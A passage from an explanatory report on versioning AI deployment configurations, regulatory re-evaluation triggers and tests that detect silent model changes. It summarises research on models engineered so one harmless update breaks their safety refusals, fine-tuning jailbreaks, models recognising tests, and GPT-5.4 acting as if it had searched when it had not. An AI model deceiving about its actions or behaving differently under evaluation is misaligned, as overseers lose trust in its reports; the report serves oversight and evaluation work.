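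A new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. CERRE points to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, which lets a manufacturer keep earlier test results for aspects that a modification didn't affect. For our assistant, retraining the malware filter would require new attack tests but probably not repeating the questions about income limits.

None of this binds the provider of a benefits assistant yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk classification and requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", which may not mean the same as "substantial modification". High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030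 even without such changes. A three-year contract signed in December 2026 would end eight months before that deadline.

### Rules for models

Other rules apply to the model rather than the product built on it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI set an indicative threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. A company takes on a model provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations. The provider duties have applied since August 2025. A reworded prompt involves no training, and a separate filter isn't part of the model, so neither would count.

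The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor measure of how much its safety has changed. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* cites earlier work in which overfitting a model on as few as ten harmless examples jailbroke it. An integrator could do this with a tiny fraction of the original training compute, far below the threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what a buyer needs. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They agree to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Further training, new tools, more computing per answer and serious incidents can be grounds for an update. When a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the new risk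 assessment before releasing the change.

A change to a filter could count under the Code if the developer's safety argument depends on that filter. If a developer argues that a model can help with biological weapons but that its classifiers block nearly all requests for such help, then making the classifiers much looser undermines the argument. Making the system prompt friendlier normally wouldn't. The Code is in operation but voluntary, and developers send the full reports to the AI Office rather than to customers.

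California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough, and must explain them in their safety frameworks. A new system prompt or separate filter probably doesn't count as a change to the model itself, and a developer could write its criteria so that neither ever counts. A buyer can read the framework to check whether they do.

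### Three triggers with different consequences

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

A component trigger applies when the provider edits part of the deployment configuration: a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, set of tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into units for the model). The provider must disclose the change in a log within a fixed period, even if nobody has measured its effect.

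Under a drift trigger, the provider updates the documentation when the model's behaviour on a large collection of prompts changes by more than a set amount. To measure the change, the provider might convert the answers into embeddings and calculate how far their distribution has shifted, or check how often the model still follows a required output format.

A capability trigger leads to a full re-evaluation. It applies if a model's score on a set of benchmarks crosses a threshold, if its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or if it shows a new dangerous capability.

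For the benefits assistant, a reworded greeting would add one line to a log. If the rewording also made answers much shorter, it might cause enough drift to require a documentation update. If it made the assistant stop refusing dangerous requests, the evaluators would have to test the assistant again. This graduated approach is much more practical than a single threshold, and it covers the layers that most current rules miss.

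The drift and capability triggers depend on tests that somebody has to run after each change, so they only save money if those screening tests are much cheaper than a full evaluation. They also need sensible thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall leave to others. Suppose a system refuses 90% of the prompts in a safety test, and a change of 3 percentage points triggers re-evaluation. If each run draws 500 fresh prompts, the standard error of the difference between two runs is

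√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.9 points

A difference of 3 points or more would then turn up by chance in about 11% of comparisons. A provider that made 40 harmless changes a year would face four or five needless re-evaluations. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.95 points and the false alarm rate to about 0.2%. Reusing the same prompts would reduce the noise further but make the test easier to game.

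### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some future changes to an AI-based medical device before the device goes on sale. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the data and tests it will use to check each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided they stay within the plan and pass its tests. The ordinary rules on new submissions apply to other changes.

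For example, a regulator might let a manufacturer retrain its scan-reading program on images from new scanner models, as long as the program's accuracy on a reserved set of scans doesn't fall below a stated level. The regulator has already approved the pass mark as well as the type of change, so the manufacturer can't choose an easier test after seeing the results.

The AI Act has a similar but less detailed provision. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. CERRE adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

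An approved change to one system can cause failures in another that depends on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarms afterwards. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy improves for elderly patients. But the alarm system's maker validated it on the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are deteriorating, even though it hasn't changed. Similarly, if a developer improved a model, an integrator's filter tuned to the old model's answers could start missing answers it should block.

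A predetermined plan would suit the parts of the benefits assistant that the integrator controls. It might allow wording changes that don't alter the eligibility instructions, and filter thresholds anywhere in a range that the evaluators have tested. The integrator doesn't know how the developer will change its classifiers or how the host will change its serving software, so those companies would need their own plans.

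### Five changes under five rules

The table below shows how differently these rules treat five ordinary changes. It assumes that the provider didn't foresee the change in its original EU assessment, and that the EU's high-risk rules already apply. The entries for the legal rules are interpretations of general wording, which regulators might read differently. The table omits the Commission's computing threshold because none of the five changes involves enough training to reach it.

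| Change | EU high-risk rules | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | FDA-style plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Counts if it affects compliance or purpose | Seldom counts | Probably doesn't count | Log it; do more if tests move | Allowed if the plan covers wording |
| Loosened filter threshold | Likely to count | Counts if the risk argument depends on the filter | Probably doesn't count | Log it; re-evaluate if refusals change enough | Allowed within the tested range |
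| Emergency tightening | May count | The attack behind it may count | Probably doesn't count | Log it; re-evaluate if refusals change enough | Allowed if the plan covers emergencies |
| A tenth of traffic to a smaller model | May count; unclear for a trial | Seldom counts | Doesn't count if the smaller model is already on sale | Log it; do more if tests move | Allowed if the plan covers both models |
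| Lower numerical precision | Counts if accuracy or robustness suffers | Seldom counts | Depends on the developer's criteria | No clear duty to log; act if tests move | Allowed if the plan covers the new format |

The EU's definition has no exception for safer settings. Tightening a filter can make the assistant less accurate for some residents, which could affect compliance. Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger also covers significant increases or decreases in refusals.

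Routing a tenth of the traffic to a smaller model is easy to miss with an average. Suppose the usual model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and the smaller one refuses 75. The service as a whole then refuses

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93

This is a fall of only 2 points, so it wouldn't set off a 3-point trigger. But people whose requests go to the smaller model now get answers to 25 dangerous requests in 100 instead of 5. To catch this, the provider would need to test each route separately and apply the threshold to the worst one.

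The law is also unclear if the provider describes the routing as an experiment. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that showing some users an updated version inside a live service could be either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. Either way, a buyer whose residents are in the experimental group presumably cares about the answers those residents get.

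The three-trigger proposal doesn't clearly cover reductions in numerical precision. Abraham and Bucknall leave precision off their list of components because they classify quantization as a change to the model. The list is only illustrative, but a host could reasonably conclude that it needn't log a move from 16 bits to 8 unless a test detected a difference. Duan's experiments suggest that quantization rarely does much harm to activation probes, so full re-evaluation would usually be excessive. But logging the change would take almost no effort, so precision should be on the list.

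### Urgent fixes, ignored notices and gamed thresholds

A provider that discovers a serious attack can't wait for approval before deploying a fix, so rules that require an assessment before release work badly in this case. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger causes less difficulty because the provider can make the change first and log it afterwards. The notice could give the time of the change, the layer affected and the evaluation results that may no longer apply, without describing the attack to people who might copy it.

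Emergency changes still need testing afterwards, because they can catch harmless requests, as Anthropic's July classifier did. If an emergency filter stayed in place for a year without a test, the agency might never find out which residents' requests it was blocking. A reasonable rule would let a provider tighten a safeguard immediately, then run the tests within a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. Loosening a safeguard is rarely urgent and can wait for the test results.

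Too many notices would also be a problem. If the agency receives a hundred messages a year about tokenizers and server software, its procurement officer will probably stop reading them and may miss the one about the self-harm filter. The provider could log every change but send messages only about those that might void a result the agency relies on. Even if nobody read the log every day, it would help trace problems later. When users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's release numbers made it possible to work out afterwards which versions contained the bug.

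Fixed thresholds are harder to defend. Abraham and Bucknall accept that providers may optimise for the reference tests while behaviour drifts elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders some that the provider can't see, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it. Rotation makes results harder to compare, because a fall of 3 points might only reflect harder questions. To rule that out, the tester also has to put the new questions to the old configuration, which is possible only if the provider can still run it.

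A provider can also stay under a threshold by making many small changes, deliberately or not. If ten edits each lower refusals by 2 points, refusals fall by 20 points in total, but a 3-point trigger that compares each version with the previous one never goes off. CERRE suggests periodic reviews of whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns about the extra cost. A cheaper safeguard is to compare every version with the last one that evaluators tested in full. The trigger would then go off at the second edit, when the total drop reached 4 points.

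Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist all of this because of the compliance costs, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They also propose legal protection for outsiders who run benchmarks in the public interest, since disclosure is less useful if a provider's terms forbid anyone from checking it.

### Why an old test can't cover new weights

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* includes a proof that even unlimited questions to a model can't show whether it will stay aligned after an update.

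A model with only two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by *w₁* and then by *w₂*:

output = w₂ × w₁ × input

In model P, both weights are 1. In model Q, *w₁* is 10 and *w₂* is 0.1. Both models return the number they receive, so you can't tell them apart by their outputs. Each model is then trained for one step to give a slightly lower output when the input is 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers each weight by a small step size, say 0.01, times the *other* weight.

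| | w₁ after the step | w₂ after the step | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Model Q | 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 9.999 | 0.1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0 | 0 |

The same update barely changes P but wipes out Q's output. The paper's proof produces this kind of difference by multiplying one layer of a network by an invertible matrix *A* and the next by *A*⁻¹. The two cancel, so every answer stays the same, but *A* still affects how the network responds to training. In a large network, *A* has enough entries that someone can choose it so that one harmless update produces a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers someone can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

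The researchers then used a different training method to build language models with a similar weakness. Their altered version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe responses to about 95% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. After one training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples, the share fell to under 9%. The unaltered model stayed at about 97% after the same step.

The weakness depended on the update's data and step size. When the researchers used maths problems for the update instead, the altered model still responded safely to 92% of the requests. With a step size a tenth as large, they couldn't produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards. They had trained these models to fail, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility.

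The theorem gives buyers a good reason to treat new weights as voiding earlier results about behaviour, even if the developer calls the update minor and the old model passed every test. Testing after an update can still be useful, because evaluators can then examine the new model directly. The theorem covers only updates to the weights, so it doesn't show that a reworded prompt or a new filter is dangerous.

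### Replaying real conversations

If new weights always call for new tests, the amount of work those tests take matters a lot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, July 2026) describes an approach that needs much less hand-written material. The researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted how often the replies were unsafe or dishonest. After OpenAI released the new model, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations to check the forecasts.

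The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while predictions based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were correct in 7. The replayed conversations also looked real to the model. A detector classified about 5% of them as tests, which is close to the rate for actual traffic, compared with 99–100% of conventional evaluations. This reduces the worry that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

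The forecasts were less impressive against a simple baseline that assumes no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially, which are the ones a buyer would most want to know about.

The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors, including this one, seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the live service. Even OpenAI, with its own model and traffic, had trouble reproducing the deployment configuration closely enough.

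Williams and colleagues also found that, in the median category, rates of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The researchers caution that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments complicate the comparison, and users' questions also change over time. Still, a rule that triggers tests only when a new model arrives could miss a lot of variation.

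The study tested new models, but an integrator could use the same method to test new prompts or filters. Before changing its prompt, it could replay 3,000 past questions from residents under the old and new wording and compare the answers. If it found no serious failures among the new answers, the true failure rate on similar questions would probably be below about 1 in 1,000, because the 95% upper confidence limit after *n* independent trials with no failures is roughly 3/*n*. The agency would have to protect the residents' privacy first. OpenAI removed identifying details and used conversations only from people who allowed it to use their data to improve models.

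Public conversations are a weaker substitute. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict which of two models would misbehave more often. They were right in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Their estimates of how often the models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. The main study left out API and enterprise conversations, so its accuracy for a benefits assistant is unknown.

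Replaying ordinary conversations would be a good screening test for the drift and capability triggers, but it can't replace testing by a determined attacker. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Residents asking about food assistance will seldom try to get help with malware, so a very large replay of their questions would still be a poor test of whether a loosened cybersecurity filter works.

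## How to version a deployment configuration

A configuration record is a written account of what an AI service consisted of at a given time. It lists every layer, from the model weights to the agency's policy manual, with an identifier for each, the date it took effect and the organisation that controls it. Without such an account, nobody can log changes to the service or compare it with the last version that evaluators tested in full.

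When anyone changes a layer, the provider issues a new record under a new identifier and keeps the old one unaltered. Evaluators print the identifier for the configuration they tested in their report, and every API response carries the identifier of the record then in force. The agency can then compare the identifier in the report with the one in current responses. If they match, the provider is asserting that nothing listed in the record has changed, but the agency needs other methods to check whether that is true.

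None of the developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey does all this, but several proposals contain large parts of it. The closest is the "evaluation identity record" in TAIRC's *Version Drift*, a newsletter essay. Its fields include the snapshot behind any alias, the instructions, the generation settings, the tool permissions and the moderation rules. For retrieval, it adds the versions of the documents and the date the software ingested them. It also records the test questions, the scoring code and the version of any AI model that judges the answers. The judge's version matters because switching to a stricter judge lowers the assistant's score even though the assistant hasn't changed.

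*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) calls for an AI equivalent of the lockfile, partly because some components only work properly together. For example, retrieval software uses an embedding model to turn documents into a searchable index. If an operator updates the embedding model but keeps the old index, the service keeps running without any obvious error. A record that listed both the model and the index would show the mismatch.

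A lockfile also lets a programmer reinstall old versions. A customer can't do the same with a record of a hosted service, because the customer has no copy of the weights. Replicate, the host that identifies each deployment by a hash, comes closest to allowing this, since customers can still call its old versions.

### Fixing a secret prompt with a hash

A version label works only if people remember to change it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of AI developers' published safety frameworks, found nine files that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had replaced without giving them a new version identifier. A hash would have exposed all nine. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the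 same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a long, unguessable text from its hash.

A hash lets a provider commit to a system prompt without publishing it. On the day of the test, the provider hashes the prompt and the evaluator prints the hash in the report. Six months later, the provider hashes the prompt then in use. If the two hashes match, the prompts are identical, character for character. In a dispute, the provider can show the text to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor can compute the hash independently. The provider has to keep the old text for this to work.

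A hash hides a long prompt well but can reveal a short setting, because anyone can hash every possible value and see which one matches. A filter threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 with two decimals, for example, has only 101 possible values. People could also use a prompt's hash to confirm that a leaked copy is accurate. The usual remedy is to add a long, secret random string to the text before hashing it. The provider must reuse the same string until the text changes, or the hash will change when the text hasn't.

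Prompts that include today's date cause a similar problem, since their hash would change every day. The provider can instead hash the template, with a blank where the date goes, and list the date as a variable.

### What a hash can't tell a buyer

A hash shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. The differences in those nine replaced files included an added hyperlink, some altered dashes and the corrected spelling of a contributor's surname. *Silent Revision* judged all of these immaterial, but each would have changed the hash as completely as a new safety commitment would.

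To find out whether a change matters, someone has to compare behaviour. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in AI systems, suggests a simple measure for this:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here *x* is a request, and *gₜ(x)* is the kind of outcome that version *t* produces for it, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which the kind of outcome differs between two consecutive versions. Testers estimate *D* on a fixed set of requests.

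Suppose the old and new assistants each decline 30 of 1,000 test questions, but only 10 of those questions are the same. The refusal rate is 3% both times, but 20 questions have gone from declined to answered and 20 from answered to declined, so *D* is 4% and the integrator has 40 cases to read. Some of the changes may be improvements. If word choice is random, two runs of an unchanged system would also differ a little, so running the old version twice helps show how much difference to expect.

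*RADE* warns that the measure misses changes in content when the kind of outcome stays the same. If the new version answers the same questions but gets the income limit wrong, *D* is zero, so the agency would still need its questions with known answers.

### Existing standards and guidance

An Australian Government standard covers some of this. *Statement 7* requires agencies to apply version management to an AI system's model, datasets, training algorithm and hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose for training), with timestamps, authorship and changes since the last version. It also recommends that audit logs include a commit hash identifying the state of all elements, and that users have a simple way to see which version of each component was in use when the system made a decision. It mentions appeals and court cases as reasons to keep this information, and benefits offices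 handle many appeals.

The standard doesn't name system prompts or filters, although a broad reading of "end-to-end" could include them. It exempts third-party software products from the mandatory version-control criterion, on the ground that other controls apply to them. But its introduction requires agencies to capture the information behind a decision for all AI products, including third-party tools that need little or no code. An Australian agency that buys a hosted assistant could reasonably be unsure how much of the standard applies.

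AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* calls for a full version history and a documented owner for prompts, behavioural configurations and tool permissions. At the lowest of its five maturity levels, developers keep prompts inside application code and have no earlier version to return to. At the highest, a team can trace every change in its quality measurements to a specific version of the agent's behaviour and can restore an earlier version within minutes. The guidance doesn't mention filters. It is written for customers who build agents, so an integrator could follow it fully while AWS changed the layers beneath the agent.

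Software producers already issue bills of materials, which list a program's components so that customers can check, for example, whether any has a newly discovered flaw. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, as widely used formats, and finds that current standards don't capture the full complexity of AI systems.

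Tools that extend these formats to AI mostly begin with the model. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a generator for SPDX 3.0, which has profiles for AI and datasets, and gives datasets, weights, training pipelines and runtime dependencies as examples of what to document. The CycloneDX generator used in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and lists it as a component with its licences and documentation.

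Some extensions record more. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds a SHA-256 hash of the model, along with runtime details such as quantization. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes a hash of configuration files, which would cover a system prompt if the integrator keeps it in one of those files. *Minimum Elements*, one developer's first attempt on GitHub to map AI fields to CycloneDX, records guardrails as a link to outside documentation, under the type "other". Such a link doesn't identify a version of the filter.

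The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the most official list in May 2026, as voluntary minimum elements for AI bills of materials. The list includes hashes for models and datasets, and a version and timestamp for the system as a whole. It mentions input and output filters only as an example of a security control, and it has no separate element for system prompts. On a generous reading, a filter could be listed as another model and given a hash, since many filters are classifiers with weights, but there is no equally natural place for the prompt.

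*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) helps explain the omission. By its criteria, a model consists of parameters that developers set during the build phase and that usually stay fixed after deployment. A system prompt can be a core component of the AI *system*, but it isn't part of the model because it isn't made of parameters. Even a conscientious person will therefore leave the prompt out when filling in a form that begins with "describe your model".

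### Semantic versioning

The Australian standard builds on semantic versioning, which the Australian government already requires for APIs. Customers can judge from the version number how disruptive an update may be. In 1.4.2, for example, the first digit changes when an update may break software that relies on the program, the second when it adds a compatible feature, and the third when it only fixes a fault.

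Several proposals would apply this to AI. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog on AI engineering, splits an agent's version into four numbers, including one for prompts and guardrails and another for the model and its settings. This improves on a single number because it distinguishes a daily prompt edit from new weights.

It is hard to decide which digit of the version number to change. tianpan.co's *The Shared-Prompt Flag Day* (2026) gives the example of a security team that adds eight words to a shared prompt to tighten refusals. That team sees an improvement, but another team's software, which recognises refusals by their wording, begins to misread them, and its test score drops by two points. The same edit is a patch for some users and a major change for others, and the prompt's author can't tell in advance which it will be for a given user.

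Safety evaluations have the same difficulty, because whether a change is material depends on the safety claim being made. A digit in a version number can record only the provider's overall opinion. It would be better for the provider to identify each configuration with a hash and add a separate note about which kinds of test the change might affect. A buyer who disagrees with the note can still use the hash to tell that the configuration has changed.

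| Form | Model | System prompt | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Government standard | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| AWS guidance | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Basic SPDX and CycloneDX tools | Yes | Usually missing | Usually missing |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group elements | Yes, with a hash | Not named | As an example of a security control |
| tianpan.co's four numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
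| TAIRC's identity record | Yes | Yes, as text or a hash | Yes |

The two forms that cover everything are a blog post and a newsletter, neither of which binds anyone.

### A record for the benefits assistant

The short example below is record 41 for our imaginary agency's assistant, in force from November 24, 2026. Its identifiers are invented and its hashes are shortened.

| Layer | Controlled by | Identifier | Since |
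|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Snapshot W-7 | September 14 |
| Built-in filters | Developer | Hash 7c1e (contents withheld) | November 3 |
| Host's system prompt | Host | Unknown | Unknown |
| Router | Host | Rule set 12 | October 6 |
| Precision and serving software | Host | 16-bit, release 5.2 | November 20 |
| Integrator's system prompt | Integrator | Hash a93f | November 24 |
| Decoding settings | Integrator | File 4 | June 15 |
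| Self-harm detector | Integrator | Version 6 | August 17 |
| Self-harm threshold | Integrator | 0.70 | June 15 |
| Benefits calculator | Integrator | Version 2.3 | October 1 |
| Policy manual | Agency | Edition 11, hash e05b | November 2 |

The words "withheld" and "unknown" follow a rule in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. Whoever writes a bill of materials should state whether they don't know the missing information or are withholding it. In this record, the buying agency can tell whether the developer's filters have changed, although it can't read them. It can't tell whether the host has a system prompt, but it knows whom to ask.

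The integrator's self-harm filter blocks any draft answer that scores above 0.70. Caseworkers complain that it blocks supportive replies to distressed residents, so on December 1 the integrator raises the threshold to 0.80. In the threshold's row, the identifier changes from 0.70 to 0.80 and the date changes to December 1. The whole record becomes record 42. The other ten rows stay the same, including the one for the detector, which still produces the same scores.

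The agency's file lists the layers on which each result depends, so working out what lapses is mostly a matter of looking them up.

| Result in the file | Effect of the new threshold |
|---|---|
| Study of what the weights can do with filters removed | Still applies |
| Test of the developer's malware filter | Still applies |
| 200 questions about income limits | Still applies, apart from any answer the filter used to block |
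| Test of harmful answers in 300 conversations about self-harm | Lapses; run again |
| Count of supportive answers blocked in 500 messages | Lapses; run again |

The integrator can do much of the new testing with little effort if it has kept the assistant's draft answers, including the blocked ones, with their scores. Suppose it has 10,000 drafts. Of these, 9,940 scored 0.70 or less and pass under both thresholds, 15 scored above 0.80 and fail under both, and only the 45 in between have a different outcome. Two caseworkers could read those 45 in an afternoon and might find 38 supportive replies and 7 that no resident should see. The agency could then decide about the threshold after seeing the actual answers.

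This shortcut works only because nothing else has changed, which the integrator can confirm from the record. If the integrator had moved to version 7 of the detector, every score could be different, and it would have to score all 10,000 drafts again. If the developer had changed the weights, the drafts would be out of date too.

Even here, the agency should run the 300 conversations again, with some new attempts to get past the filter, because the 45 old drafts are not a complete test. Once the filter lets through an answer it used to block, the conversation continues in a way no saved transcript shows. Someone trying to get harmful advice could also aim for answers that score 0.75.

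### Objections to versioning filters

Providers sometimes update filters within hours of learning about a new attack and may not want paperwork to delay them, but software can create a record automatically at release. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a filter platform that works much like this. Each version is immutable, and engineers can send an urgent patch straight to production because it is added as a new version alongside the old ones. Slower checks on detection quality continue separately. Versioning makes the fast updates safe because the operator can return to the previous filter at once.

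The volume of records is a more serious worry. CISA's guidance warns that cloud services change so often that a new bill of materials for every change could overwhelm both provider and customer, and suggests that customers could fetch snapshots through an API. A provider that changed something every hour would issue 8,760 records a year. At 5 kilobytes each, they would total about 44 megabytes, which the agency's software could easily search for changes that affect a result on file. The records would have to be machine-readable, and Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine developers offer even a changelog in that form. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* also asks providers for machine-readable changelogs, so that researchers can tell when a published result may no longer hold.

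Disclosing filter versions could help attackers to some extent. Someone developing an attack would learn when the filter had changed, and during a gradual release could keep sending requests until one reached the old version. An attacker whose method already works gains little, because they can tell from the answer that it got through. The provider can reduce the remaining risk by putting only one identifier for the whole record in each response, so that a new identifier could just as well mean a new server release as a new filter. It could also send a one-off code that only the customer and authorised evaluators can look up. Hiding the version entirely would protect the filter slightly better, but buyers could not tell which filter they have.

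Staged releases mean that several configurations run at once, which is the best reason to put an identifier in every response. The filter platform already routes each customer's requests to a particular version. If a provider is running two prompts, three filters and two releases of its serving software, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible configurations, but the provider has to describe only seven components and record which ones handled each request.

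However, a record that changed with every difference between servers would be hard to use. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 223 fingerprints for one OpenAI model name in two months. The provider could log hardware details separately and issue a new record identifier only when a layer that could plausibly affect an evaluation changes. That brings back some of the judgement that hashes were supposed to remove, so the provider should at least publish the list of layers it leaves out.

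Personalisation needs a similar compromise. If the assistant stores the fact that a resident has two children, that fact affects its answers, but giving every resident a separate configuration would be impractical and bad for privacy. The record can identify the version of the memory feature and its rules but leave out what the feature has stored. Evaluators would then test the feature with invented residents.

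Companies that don't share information about their layers can still link their records. The developer hashes its record and passes the hash to the host, the host includes it in its own record, and the integrator does the same with the host's hash. If the developer changes a filter, its hash changes, and so do the host's and the integrator's. The agency sees the change and can follow the links to the company responsible, without any company revealing a prompt.

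CISA's guidance also allows linked bills of materials, but they count as complete coverage only if the recipient can open all of them. A chain of hashes doesn't meet that standard, because the agency can learn from it that the developer changed something but not what changed. It also depends on every company taking part. If the host refuses, the integrator has to write "unknown" in the host's rows, and the chain to the developer may also break.

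### Confidential and public disclosure

A provider can disclose a record without showing all of it to everyone, and regulators have already allowed this for ordinary software. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the US Commerce Department proposed that makers of connected vehicles file a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the final rule instead required them to certify that they had checked their supply chains and to keep supporting documents that the department could request.

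The developer of an AI service could reasonably publish the record's identifier and date, give buyers the row for each layer, and let evaluators read the prompts and filter rules under a confidentiality agreement. Buyers seldom need the exact filter rules, but they do need to know that the rules changed on November 3 and whether anyone has tested the filter since.

Keeping the identifiers themselves confidential would be a mistake. A researcher who isn't a customer couldn't tell which configuration a published evaluation covered, and a second agency considering the same assistant couldn't tell whether the first agency's results applied to it. Publishing an identifier made from a properly randomised hash reveals very little about the configuration.

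If a provider is willing to publish the contents as well, outsiders can track changes without relying on leaks, which are otherwise their only source. *Configuration, Not Conscience* traced 12 dated releases of the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude Sonnet and found that an average of 1,319 words were added or removed between consecutive releases. Leaked prompts showed a very different amount of change, which the study attributes to instability in the leaked material.

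## How a buyer can check that the served system is the evaluated one

If the developer in the benefits example retrained its filter but forgot to issue a new record, the identifiers in the evaluation report and in current API responses would still match even though the system had changed. Anyone with an account can try to detect such a change from outside by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. A buyer can also ask for a statement of what the hardware running the model has loaded, signed by that hardware, which only the provider can supply.

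### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently twice. A tester has to compare collections of answers and work out whether they differ by more than chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a way to do this with nothing but text:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue random passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
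2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a reference, and ten from the API under test. The reference can be public weights on the tester's own computer, or the same API at an earlier date.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate how far apart the two collections are:

   distance = average match within the reference + average match within the API − 2 × average match between them

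5. Shuffle the answers between the two collections at random, recalculate the distance, and repeat this 1,000 times.

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, while two answers from different sources match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If only 4 of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, chance would rarely produce a distance that large, and the two sources probably differ.

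In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected alterations such as quantization a median of 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Together AI's passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that no provider saw the results before publication.

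A tester can also use the developer's own API as the reference for a closed model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested resellers this way and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the right model, because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

Our agency could compare its host with the developer in the same way, but both might have changed since the safety evaluation. To let us compare today's service with the configuration they tested, the evaluators would have to save a few hundred answers from that configuration and publish them with their report. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, that would add about a dollar to the cost of an evaluation.

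### Low-cost change detectors

Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes very cheaply. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log-probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests because of server load and hardware, so the method averages them over several requests before comparing two periods:

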